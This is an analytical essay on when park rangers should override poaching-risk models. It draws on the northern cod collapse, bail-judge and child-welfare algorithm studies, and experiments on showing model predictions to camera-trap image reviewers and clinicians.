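Baird and colleagues accepted that they had given trawler catch rates too much weight in the mid-1980s. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) tested how much this mattered by re-estimating the stock from survey data alone and comparing the result with estimates that also used catch rates. Catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

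This verdict isn't neutral, because Shelton had earlier defended the assessments with Murphy, when both worked for the department that produced them. It does fit the record of 1986, when the survey was misleading. The cod case shows that experts averaged two contradictory signals and got an answer that neither supported, but it is weaker evidence that the averaging destroyed the fishery.

Baird and Bishop used the averaged estimate to calculate a target catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. On 8 February the fisheries minister set the quota much higher, at 235,000 tonnes. Emery quotes this as a level that would "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its present size.

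A rough calculation shows how much the averaging raised the quota and how much the minister did. Scientists knew how many fish the boats had caught in 1988, so a higher mortality rate means that the catch came from a smaller stock and left fewer survivors. Compared with the average, the survey's rate of 0.57 implies about 30 per cent fewer adult cod at the start of 1989, and the trawlers' rate of 0.30 implies about 55 per cent more. If the target catch rises and falls with the number of adults, the survey alone would have supported roughly 90,000 tonnes and the catch rates alone roughly 190,000. Averaging therefore added perhaps 35,000 tonnes to the survey's figure. The minister then added 110,000, which took the quota above even the figure based on catch rates.

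The minister was entitled to put jobs ahead of the target, and a better estimate would not have settled whether to do so. But the promise to keep the stock near its present size was a factual claim that relied on the averaged estimate. If the stock was smaller than estimated, catching 235,000 tonnes would shrink it.

The advice for 1991 included a similar compromise, an option of 150,000 tonnes from a rule that set the next quota halfway between the target catch and the current quota. Going halfway was a choice about how fast to cut the quota, which a government can reasonably make even when it knows exactly how many fish there are. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes, and the government closed the fishery in July 1992.

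The fishery has since reopened, and Sustainable Fisheries UW reports wide disagreement about how Canada should manage it. *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes the current population model, which combines data from offshore and inshore surveys, an acoustic survey and tagged fish, and is meant to explain conflicts between them. The model allows for changes over time in the share of cod that the inshore survey can reach, so a fall in inshore catches does not necessarily mean that the stock has shrunk.

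Parks should be careful about what they take from this history. The main conflict was between a research survey and a fishing fleet, and people, not an algorithm, interpreted the data from both. The case also doesn't show that field experience is generally better than scientific measurement, since the trawler crews' catch rates came from the field and were badly misleading in the final years.

### When averaging works

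If the two antelope counts had been 290 and 310, averaging them would have been sensible. With the same standard errors and the same 20 per cent chance that each source is worthless, there would be a 91 per cent chance that both were sound. The most likely value would be 300, and combining the counts would cut the standard error from 50 to about 35. The midpoint remains the best guess here until the counts are almost 200 apart, or about four times the standard error of a single count. Beyond that, it is more likely that one source has failed than that both have missed by so much.

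Averaging also requires both signals to measure the same thing. If a forecast gives a whole grid cell a 0.6 chance of snares and a ranger estimates a 0.1 chance beside the path they walked that morning, the average of 0.35 describes neither the cell nor the path.

Averaging works best when the sources' errors are independent, because an error in one then tends to offset an error in the other. Two poaching models that learned from the same patrol records will both underestimate poaching where rangers missed snares, and averaging them won't correct that. If two sources each have a standard error of 50 and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging them reduces the standard error only to 47. Close agreement between such models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent ones.

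Even when two readings contradict each other, a middle figure can be reasonable for some decisions. A manager who has to order ear tags for either 100 or 500 antelope might order 300, then buy more or return the spares. The manager does this because being moderately wrong either way is cheaper than risking a large error, not because they believe there are 300 antelope. This works because part of an order of tags is still useful, whereas a patrol that travels only part of the way to a site rarely is.

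### Two suspected camps

Suppose poachers have a camp somewhere along a ten-kilometre valley. The model places it near kilometre 1, and a ranger who saw smoke places it near kilometre 5. Each source has a standard error of half a kilometre and a 20 per cent chance of being worthless, so this is the antelope example with distances instead of numbers. One team has time to search only one kilometre thoroughly enough to find any camp there.

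If the team averages the two signals and searches around kilometre 3, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding the camp. The chance is 32 per cent at either kilometre 1 or kilometre 5. Two teams, one at each site, would have a 64 per cent chance between them.

Software that averages two risk maps cell by cell avoids this mistake, because the combined map still shows two separate hot spots with little risk between them. The mistake happens when someone averages the locations or picks a route through the middle as a compromise between the model and the ranger. The first hour would be better spent flying a drone over one of the sites or calling someone who lives nearby. If neither is possible and there is only one team, someone has to choose a site, and these numbers give almost no reason to prefer either.

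## When an observer should be able to override the model

In the example of the two suspected camps, the model and the ranger were equally reliable, so it hardly mattered who chose the site. Usually there are better grounds for trusting one than the other. Letting whichever is more accurate overall decide every time would waste much of what rangers know, because a ranger whose guesses are worse than the model's on most days may still be right on the days when they have seen something.

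### Who is right in which disagreements

Suppose a ranger and a model each judge whether there are poachers in each of 100 cells. They agree on 70 cells and are right on 60 of those. On the other 30, the model is right on 20 and the ranger on 10. Overall, the model gets 80 right and the ranger 70, so a park that had to rely on the same one for every cell should choose the model.

But suppose the ranger had found fresh signs in 10 of the 30 disputed cells and was right about eight of them. In the other 20, the ranger had only a hunch and was right about two. If the park lets the ranger overrule the model only when there are fresh signs, it gets 86 cells right, more than either would alone. Whether the ranger can override the model should therefore depend on which of them is usually right in that kind of disagreement, whatever their overall records.

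Whether an observer can override the model should also depend on how serious each mistake is. Suppose a patrol uses one unit of time and fuel, and missing a poacher does harm equal to five units. A patrol that would catch any poachers present is then worth sending when the risk is above 20 per cent. A ranger who wants to search a cell that the model rates as safe only has to be right more than one time in five, while a ranger who wants to skip a cell that it rates as dangerous has to be right more than four times in five.

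### Fresh tracks in a quiet valley

Suppose the model gives a valley a 10 per cent risk of having poachers in it today, and a ranger then finds fresh tracks of a kind that is eight times as likely if poachers are there. Out of 1,000 mornings with that risk, poachers would be present on 100, and the ranger might see such tracks on 40 of those. Herders or honey collectors might leave similar tracks on 45 of the other 900. Poachers are therefore present on 40 of the 85 mornings with tracks, or 47 per cent. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by eight gives the same answer, 8 to 9.

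At a 10 per cent risk the trip wasn't worthwhile, and at 47 per cent it is, so the ranger should be able to override the model. This assumes that the patrol would catch any poachers who are there. If it might miss them, the expected benefit is smaller, and at a 47 per cent risk the trip is only worthwhile if the team has at least a 43 per cent chance of catching them. That is high for a blind search but more realistic with a trail to follow. If the team was already on its way to a cell that has a 60 per cent risk and is just as easy to search, it should keep going and report the tracks by radio.

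Now suppose another team had logged the same tracks the evening before and the model had already used them. The risk is still 10 per cent, because that figure already reflects the tracks. Without them it would have been about 1.4 per cent. A ranger who raises it to 47 per cent is counting the same evidence twice, and the override sends a team on a trip that isn't worthwhile. Rangers can avoid this only if they know which data the forecast used and when those data were last updated. A quarterly forecast probably includes the snares that everyone remembers from last year, but it can't include this morning's footprints.

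Trained professionals make this mistake too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. An abstract of the work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) gives two reasons: the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the second mistake correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, the value of AI advice depends partly on what the advice adds to what the person already knows.

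Another likely mistake, described in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, is to average one's own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time. A ranger who always gives the map 70 per cent of the weight would trust it too much after finding fresh tracks and perhaps too little on an ordinary morning.

### What rangers learn that the model has not used

Fresh signs of poaching are the clearest case for an override, although following them isn't always the best response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) criticises earlier patrol plans for ignoring what rangers see on patrol. In its simulation, a ranger and a poacher moved around a grid, each leaving footprints that the other could see only in their current cell. The ranger scored points for removing snares and catching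 the poacher, and lost points when a snare caught an animal.

One simple strategy was to walk along the edge of the park until footprints appeared and then follow them. On the largest grid, seven cells by seven with animals scattered at random, it scored −4.06 against a poacher who had learned to counter it, while a strategy that the computer had learned scored −0.54. This shows that a ranger who always follows footprints is easy to exploit. In one simulation, a patrol trained in a similar way to the learned strategy followed the footprints, caught the poacher, worked out where he had come in and removed a snare there. The main comparison didn't include a fixed route, so it doesn't show how much a patrol gains by reacting at all.

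The survey *Poaching Detection Technologies* describes a software tool that plans a route for intercepting fleeing suspects and updates it as rangers send new information.

Tips from local people are the other main source of information that models lack. In *Safeguarding Sumatran tigers*, Linkie, Martyr and colleagues (2015) studied patrols in Indonesia's Kerinci Seblat National Park, which has about 60 informants. Rangers check each tip with other staff or contacts before acting on it. Patrols that followed tips were 48 per cent more likely to detect snares than routine patrols in 2009, and 41 per cent more likely in 2010. The researchers call the effect significant, but their comparison of statistical models gives it only modest support. On a scale from 0 to 1, the support for including tips in the model was 0.26 in 2009 and 0.54 in 2010.

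The difference was larger in two Amazonian reserves where residents patrol as volunteers. Franco, Morcatty and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Amazon conservation through community‐based voluntary patrolling*, analysed almost 20,000 outings from 2003 to 2013. Tips prompted only 5 per cent of them, but those outings uncovered 363 of the 1,260 crimes, or 36 per 100 outings, compared with about five per 100 on routine outings. Most of the crimes were illegal fishing, which may be easier to report as it happens than a hidden snare. Routine patrols still found 71 per cent of the crimes, so a programme that waited for tips would have missed most of them.

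Both studies compared tips with routine patrols, not with a forecast. They support letting rangers divert to follow up a checked tip, but they can't show how often a tip would be right when it contradicted a good model's forecast.

The absence of a tip is also evidence, though weaker. *Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) includes this in a model of patrols with informants. Suppose a known poacher has a 30 per cent chance of striking, and an informant would hear about half of his trips. If the informant reports nothing, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The calculation is the same as for a patrol that finds nothing, with the informant's chance of hearing about the trip in place of the detection probability.

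Danger to the team justifies an override even when the forecast is right. If a ranger estimates a 1 per cent chance of an ambush, and the park considers an ambush 1,000 times as bad as a wasted patrol, the risk is as bad as ten wasted patrols. Catching the poacher would make up for only five. The ranger can't measure the chance of an ambush precisely, but the estimate would have to be more than double the true figure before the patrol made sense.

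Rangers may also know that the forecast no longer applies. A new road may have opened after the training data ended, or a drought may have driven the animals to one waterhole. Rangers then have good reason to distrust the map even if they don't know where the snares are, though their own guess about where to patrol may not be much better.

### When an override deserves suspicion

An experienced ranger who remembers pulling a dozen snares out of a valley may want to keep going back, but the model has probably already learned from that patrol's report. The habit is also hard to correct because the team may find a snare on any return visit, while nobody sees what it would have found elsewhere.

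A ranger may override the model to protect someone, such as a cousin who hunts in the valley or a local official who wants patrols kept away. Franco and colleagues found that recorded crimes fell by about 80 per cent over 11 years. They think the fall was mostly real but acknowledge that some patrollers may have become more lenient or corrupt. A corrupt override is hard to detect if it steers the patrol away from a cell, because the patrol then files no report from that cell that could contradict it. Parks therefore have more reason to question a ranger who wants to avoid a high-risk cell than one who wants to visit a low-risk cell, unless the ranger is avoiding it for safety.

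*When to Follow the Tip* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models informants as players with their own goals. Some informants at Kerinci Seblat hunt illegally on a small scale. The programme pays small rewards, but it doesn't always pay for unsolicited reports, so that people have less reason to invent them.

### Why patrol plans are random

Many patrol planners deliberately add randomness to their patrols. The standard reason, given in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025), is that poachers can learn a predictable plan and work around it.

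Suppose a poacher can expect two antelope a night from valley A and one from valley B, but none from a valley with a patrol in it. The park has one team. If it always guards A because more antelope are at risk there, the poacher goes to B and takes one antelope every night. The best plan is to choose at random each night, with a two-thirds chance of A. The poacher then averages 0.67 antelope a night in either valley and can't do better by switching.

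Now suppose the rangers override the model on half of their assigned nights in B and patrol A instead, because A has more animals and they usually find more there. They are now in A on five nights out of six. A poacher who notices can average 0.83 antelope in B, 25 per cent more than before. The overrides have made the patrols easier to avoid, even though each one seemed sensible on the night.

Huang and colleagues assume that poachers gradually learn how informants' tips change patrols, but it's not clear how quickly real poachers learn this. In the simulations, the park does worse if poachers know about the informants and the planner assumes that they don't.

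An override prompted by fresh tracks harms the patrol plan less than one prompted by habit, because tracks don't appear on a schedule. But it can still do harm, because a poacher who knows that rangers always follow footprints can lay a false trail. When a team rejects a route for safety reasons, it can keep patrols hard to predict by drawing another route at random instead of choosing a favourite.

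Randomising patrols also improves the data. *Wildlife laws monitoring as an adaptive management tool in protected area management* reports that rangers at Kakum in Ghana learned to randomise their movements as far as they could, partly to make patrols more effective against poaching and partly to let researchers draw statistical conclusions from the records.

### When a child-welfare score was wrong

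An accident at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, United States, showed how staff respond to faulty scores (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, a label workers could override only with a supervisor's approval.

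The county later discovered that a fault had fed incorrect data into the model, often zeros in place of real values. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were badly wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong.

Workers sent 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory for investigation, and 57 per cent when the label was a mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases shown a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

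The workers' decisions followed the model's scores more closely after it arrived than before, so they hadn't simply ignored it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned the job without a score. For a park, this suggests showing rangers the patrol dates and routes behind a forecast, so they can notice if last month's patrols are missing.

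The study defines an error as a difference from the score the model should have given, so it shows that people can catch bad inputs, which is easier than outperforming a model that is working properly. The people in the study still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, although some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

### When judges overruled a working algorithm

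Overrides have much worse results when the algorithm is working as intended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who received a risk score for each defendant. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that judges weren't penalised for leniency. On average, overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

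When the judges overrode the algorithm, 10 per cent of them did better than it and 90 per cent did worse, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version for the Review of Economic Studies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence for a skilled minority suggestive because the study covered only 62 judges.

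The successful judges used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence on release. A ranger who wants to avoid every valley that resembles the one where poachers shot a colleague may be making a similar mistake.

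Both groups of judges had about the same number of years of experience. If rangers are similar, a park can't identify its best judges by seniority, and counting successes may not work either. Suppose routine patrols find snares 15 per cent of the time and one ranger finds them on six of 20 overrides. That is twice the normal rate, but a ranger with no special skill would do at least as well about 7 per cent of the time. In a team of 15 such rangers, at least one would probably do so by luck.

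Other recent work is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive evidence that college advisers' own judgement helped students beyond what an algorithm contributed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) find that people make too little use of AI predictions mainly because they are overconfident in their own information, and less because they distrust the AI. (They favour leaving to people the cases where the AI is unsure, which is deferral rather than override.)

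None of this research involved rangers, and fresh footprints are better evidence than a judge's impression of a defendant. Still, the research gives parks good reason to require specific new information for an override, because a general right to follow instinct would probably lead to many more bad decisions than good ones.

### Four ways to allow overrides

The rule a park chooses also affects its future forecasts, because the model learns from data collected where rangers go. Dobson, Milner‐Gulland and colleagues (2018) warn in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* that patrol records inevitably contain biases, and overrides can add more.

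| Design | What rangers may do | Effect on later training data |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Go anywhere without explaining | Records cluster where rangers expect finds, and tip-led finds look like routine ones |
| Recorded reason | Go anywhere after logging why | Records still cluster, but researchers can separate tip-led patrols from the rest |
| Veto only | Refuse a route and receive another | Records stay close to the plan, with gaps where rangers refused to go |
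| Reserved shares | Choose the destination for a fixed share of patrols | Some records don't depend on rangers' choices |

Rangers can react fastest if they are free to override the model, but their overrides can bias its estimates. Suppose patrols make 900 routine visits to cells with a 10 per cent risk and find poachers on 90. They make another 100 visits to similar cells after seeing fresh tracks and find poachers on 47. If the model's data don't distinguish the two kinds of visit, it will combine them into 137 finds in 1,000 visits and estimate the risk in all such cells at about 14 per cent, which is too high for cells without tracks and far too low for cells with them.

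Recording the reason for each override solves much of this problem, and it may take only one extra field on a form. The Amazonian volunteers noted whether each outing was routine or followed a tip. At Kerinci Seblat, nobody could reconstruct which patrols before 2009 had followed tips, so Linkie and colleagues could measure the effect of tips in only two of the 11 years. Rangers should enter the reason before they leave, because afterwards they can easily record a lucky hunch as "fresh tracks". The entry should leave out the informant's name.

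Requiring an explanation may also discourage good overrides. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Her explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame if they are wrong. Rangers may likewise follow the map because nobody will ask them why. But Allegheny County's approval rule didn't stop overrides, since about a third of the cases labelled mandatory still weren't investigated.

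Letting rangers veto a route but not choose another protects them from danger and keeps most of the random plan intact. However, it prevents them from following fresh tracks, which wastes their best information. If teams refuse to enter cells with armed camps, the model also gets no records from some of the worst places in the park, where gaps in the data are hardest to fill. Those cells should stay marked as unvisited, because recording a refusal as an empty report would make them look safe. If a team keeps refusing the same valley without a clear danger, the park could send a different team or a drone.

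A park can reserve a share of its patrols for each source, for example 60 per cent for the model's plan, 20 per cent for rangers' choices and 20 per cent for random routes. The random patrols would collect data for the model from parts of the park that neither its plan nor the rangers' choices would have covered. Some patrols should also keep returning to established areas, since Linkie and colleagues warn that poachers may come back if routine patrols there decline.

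Rangers with a limited number of overrides also have to decide when to use them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out the best policy for someone with a fixed number of overrides, which is to use one only when it would achieve more now than they could expect from saving it. Suppose a ranger has one override left for two patrols. On each patrol, overriding has an even chance of helping, and when it helps, the ranger finds four extra snares on average. Saving the override is therefore worth two extra snares on average, so the ranger should use it on the first patrol only if they expect to gain more than that.

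If most overrides gain little but a few gain a lot, rangers do better to save them for the cases with large gains. Pokharel and colleagues also examined records from a homelessness service in St Louis, where staff overrode the usual assignments most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain that pattern, but a park should still watch for rangers using up a month's overrides in the first week. Refusals for safety should never count against the limit.

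Comparing the finds from each share won't show whether to follow the rangers or the model when they disagree, because the model will also rate many of the rangers' chosen cells highly. A park could test this by tossing a coin to decide which to follow whenever they disagree and nobody's safety is at stake. It would lose some good overrides, and the answer would come slowly. If teams found snares on 15 of 50 patrols that followed the rangers and 8 of 50 that followed the model, a gap that large would still occur by luck about one time in ten, even if both were equally good at finding snares. Several parks would probably have to pool their results.

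## An experiment on showing model predictions to people who review wildlife images

Photographs are easier to experiment with than patrols because many people can judge the same picture and researchers can compare their answers with an agreed label. Two patrol teams can't search the same area under identical conditions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested what to tell reviewers about a model's prediction before they judge an image. On difficult photographs, people did best when they knew that the model had passed the image to them but not what it had predicted.

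The study is about *deferral*, in which a system passes a case to a person because its own prediction is unreliable. In deferral, unlike in an override, a rule in the system determines which cases the person decides.

### How the system chose images to pass on

The photographs came from Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project in Tanzania whose volunteers label images online. About seven in ten images contain no animal. Bondi and colleagues used a group of models to filter these out. Together, the models give each image a score m from 0 to 1 for how confident they are that it contains an animal. Two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, then determine who labels it:

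- If θ₁ ≤ m ≤ θ₂, a person labels the image.
- Otherwise, the model's label stands.

With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the system would label an image scoring 0.1 as empty and one scoring 0.9 as an animal, but would send one scoring 0.5 to a person. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many pairs on images that volunteers had already labelled, looking for the pair that would make the combined system most accurate without giving people too much work. They gave equal weight to accuracy on animal images and on empty ones.

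On these data, a single volunteer agreed with the consensus of several volunteers 96.1 per cent of the time, and the model 97.2 per cent. Always choosing the right answer when the two differed would have raised agreement to 99.4 per cent, so combining them could have improved on either alone.

The researchers chose to defer about 1 per cent of images to people, which is about 1,000 a month at a site that collects 109,000. They estimate that this would cut the work from 302 hours to three, but they calculated the 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image. They also estimate that an easy image takes one second, so reviewing everything would take about 33 hours.

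The rule relies on labels that volunteers gave without help from a model. The experiment tested the rule's assumption that people would judge the same images equally well if they knew a model had already analyzed them.

### Four messages about the same images

The researchers recruited 198 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had a short lesson on camera-trap images and practised on ten of them with the model's help. Each person then rated 80 new images on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

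The model had deferred on all 80 images, though the researchers didn't tell participants this. They had picked the images so that the model's prediction was right on 40 and wrong on 40, with equal numbers of animal images and empty scenes in each group. Each participant saw 20 images with each of four messages, and the message shown with a given image varied between participants.

| What the participant read | Correct answers |
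|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both the deferral and the prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the paper gives for pairs of messages.)

Showing people the model's predictions lowered their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so these images were hard. Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Both differences were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message warned people that an image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. The study didn't record how long people spent on each image, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

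### Why wrong predictions did more harm than right ones did good

Compared with no message, showing only the prediction raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right. On images the model got wrong, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9 per cent, clearly worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions changed people's accuracy more than correct ones did because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same images. This is a better explanation than that wrong predictions are more persuasive. When people saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3 per cent of the images that the model got right, but on only 50.5 per cent of those that it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore improve only the third of answers that were wrong in the first group, while a wrong prediction could spoil the half that were right in the second.

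The gain of 5.1 points is about 15 per cent of the answers that could have improved, and the loss of 8.7 points is about 17 per cent of those that could have got worse. People seem to have deferred to the model about one time in six, whether it was right or wrong. The loss was larger than the gain because they had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by 11.6 points when their own confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high. The model had deferred on these 80 images because its confidence was low, and its predictions for them were no more accurate than a coin toss. That made it a poor source of advice here, although taking advice when unsure is usually sensible.

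The deferral message helped people somewhat when the model's prediction was wrong. Their accuracy was about 50 per cent when they saw both the wrong prediction and the message that the model had deferred, compared with 42 per cent when they saw the wrong prediction alone.

### Who was right when people and the model disagreed

The same figures show how often people were right when they disagreed with the model. Each image either has an animal in it or doesn't, so when a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose people make 1,000 judgements without seeing a prediction, half on images the model got right and half on images it got wrong. They wrongly contradict the model in about 169 of the first 500 judgements and correctly contradict it in about 253 of the other 500. They therefore disagree with the model in 42 per cent of all judgements and are right in 60 per cent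 of those disagreements.

Bondi and colleagues also measured, image by image, how often people who received no message agreed with the model. They agreed 69.6 per cent of the time when the model was right and 44.9 per cent when it was wrong. These figures don't quite match the accuracy figures, but they lead to a similar result, that people would be right in 64 per cent of disagreements.

This is also why showing the predictions did harm. If people are right in most disagreements with the model but defer to it equally often whether they are right or wrong, they will give up more right answers than wrong ones.

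The 60 per cent figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the images. They selected them so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7 per cent of all 1,297 test images that it deferred on. If people did as well as in the experiment both on images the model got right and on images it got wrong, they would be right in only 52 per cent of disagreements. Showing the prediction would then reduce accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.8.

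More generally, if the model has a chance q of being right, showing its prediction changes people's accuracy by this many percentage points:

5.1q − 8.7(1 − q)

The result is zero when q is 0.63, so if people reacted as they did in the experiment, showing them the predictions would help on images where the model is right more than 63 per cent of the time and do harm on the rest.

Deferral itself would also achieve less than the experiment suggests. With the natural mix of images, people who received no message would be right about 60 per cent of the time, only two percentage points more than the model. If one such reviewer labelled each of the 1,297 deferred images, only about 25 more labels would be correct, in a test set of some 150,000 images. The deferral message would probably improve on that, but on images this hard, it makes little difference whether the reviewer can overrule the model.

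### How far the result reaches

The participants were new to the task, and they had some reason to trust the model too much. It was right on nine of the ten practice images but on only half of the 80 that followed. Someone who had used the model for months might have learned when to ignore it.

Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images also took the survey. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but the combination of messages affected them slightly differently than it affected the online participants. Two people are too few to show how other experts would respond.

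The statistical tests are good evidence that other people would respond similarly to these 80 images. They are weaker evidence that other images would produce the same result, because they account for differences between participants but not for chance in the choice of images. Each type had only 20 images, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages.

The model had also deferred on all 80 images. On the other 99 per cent of the test data, the model was right 97.8 per cent of the time, so a reviewer who contradicts it there is much more likely to be wrong.

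Unlike a manager who sends out a patrol, participants also didn't have to act on their answers. Bondi and colleagues warn that their specific results are unlikely to hold across other data, uses or levels of expertise.

### Later tests of deferral

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with wildlife images. Alsini (2026), in *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps. The review covers what researchers build, how they test it and whether it reaches the field, but not how a model's labels affect the people who check them. Studies from other fields support the finding that wrong predictions mislead people, but offer less support for the idea that a deferral message helps.

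The closest study is a medical one, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In it, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients whose difficulty breathing could have any combination of three causes. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Some saw all of the model's predictions. For others, the system withheld predictions that were likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. About 89 per cent of the withheld predictions were wrong.

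These are the results for the conditions where the system would withhold its prediction:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing wrong predictions did harm, as it had with the Serengeti images, and withholding them undid part of that harm. Clinicians who saw the deferral message gave no more unnecessary treatment than they did without AI, but they still missed more of the treatment that patients needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone had to tick a box saying they understood that it didn't mean this. The conditions the model did report may also have drawn attention away from the others.

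Missed treatment rose mostly among clinicians who had never used such a tool (13 points, against 2 for the rest), though the study was too small to test that difference. Clinicians always did the cases without AI before those with it, so tiredness could also have contributed.

Something similar could happen with wildlife images that contain more than one species. If a classifier labels the zebras in a picture and defers to the reviewer on a small shape behind them, the reviewer might confirm the zebras and move on. The Serengeti experiment couldn't reveal this because the model gave only one answer per image.

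Deferral can also change how people treat the predictions they do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two. Among those who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance was 53.3 per cent if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2 per cent if it had always given it. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had withheld advice (68.1 per cent against 73.4), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

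Experienced image reviewers might likewise listen more to a model that gives advice on only some pictures. But all the advice in the study was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. If a model is often wrong, listening to it more could lower accuracy.

### When showing a prediction helps

Showing people a model's output can raise or lower their accuracy, so the Serengeti experiment is not a reason to hide every prediction. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) compare people's accuracy with and without AI help on two datasets. When people sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent, seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from about 79 to 76 per cent. When they sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, seeing a shortlist of likely categories raised accuracy from about 77 to 85 per cent.

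The researchers define the value of showing a prediction as a person's chance of being wrong without it minus their chance of being wrong with it. They trained a system to estimate this value for each case and show the prediction only when the estimate was positive. On the emails, accuracy peaked at about 81 per cent when the system could show predictions for up to 30 per cent of cases, higher than when it showed all of them or none.

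On the emails, a simpler rule that showed predictions for the cases where the model was least certain never did better than showing no predictions. Uncertainty is a sign that a case is hard, but it doesn't indicate whether seeing the prediction will help the person do better. For camera traps, the score used to decide whether to defer an image shouldn't automatically be used to decide whether to show the prediction.

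Giacchetta and colleagues then tested their system on 545 people, some of whom chose when to see the AI's help. On the pictures, people were right 80 per cent of the time if the system chose when to show help and 77 per cent if they chose. On the emails, accuracy did not differ significantly, possibly because people followed 96 per cent of the predictions they had asked for but only 85 per cent of those shown without a request.

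### Judging before seeing the prediction

A project can also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the prediction. Many systems show the prediction first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia see a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend and then confirm or change it. They disagree with the estimate only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners rated as high risk go on to reoffend.

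Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy most when people saw it before giving their own judgement.

Answering first also makes people less likely to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment on medical images, participants who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They didn't take longer overall, which answers a common objection to asking people to decide first.

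The effect on accuracy varies. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes that people over-rely on AI more often when they see its answer before making their own decision, but also cites a study that found no significant difference in accuracy between seeing it before and after. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examined an earlier experiment and found that deciding first can improve how people use AI, but doesn't necessarily help them tell when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

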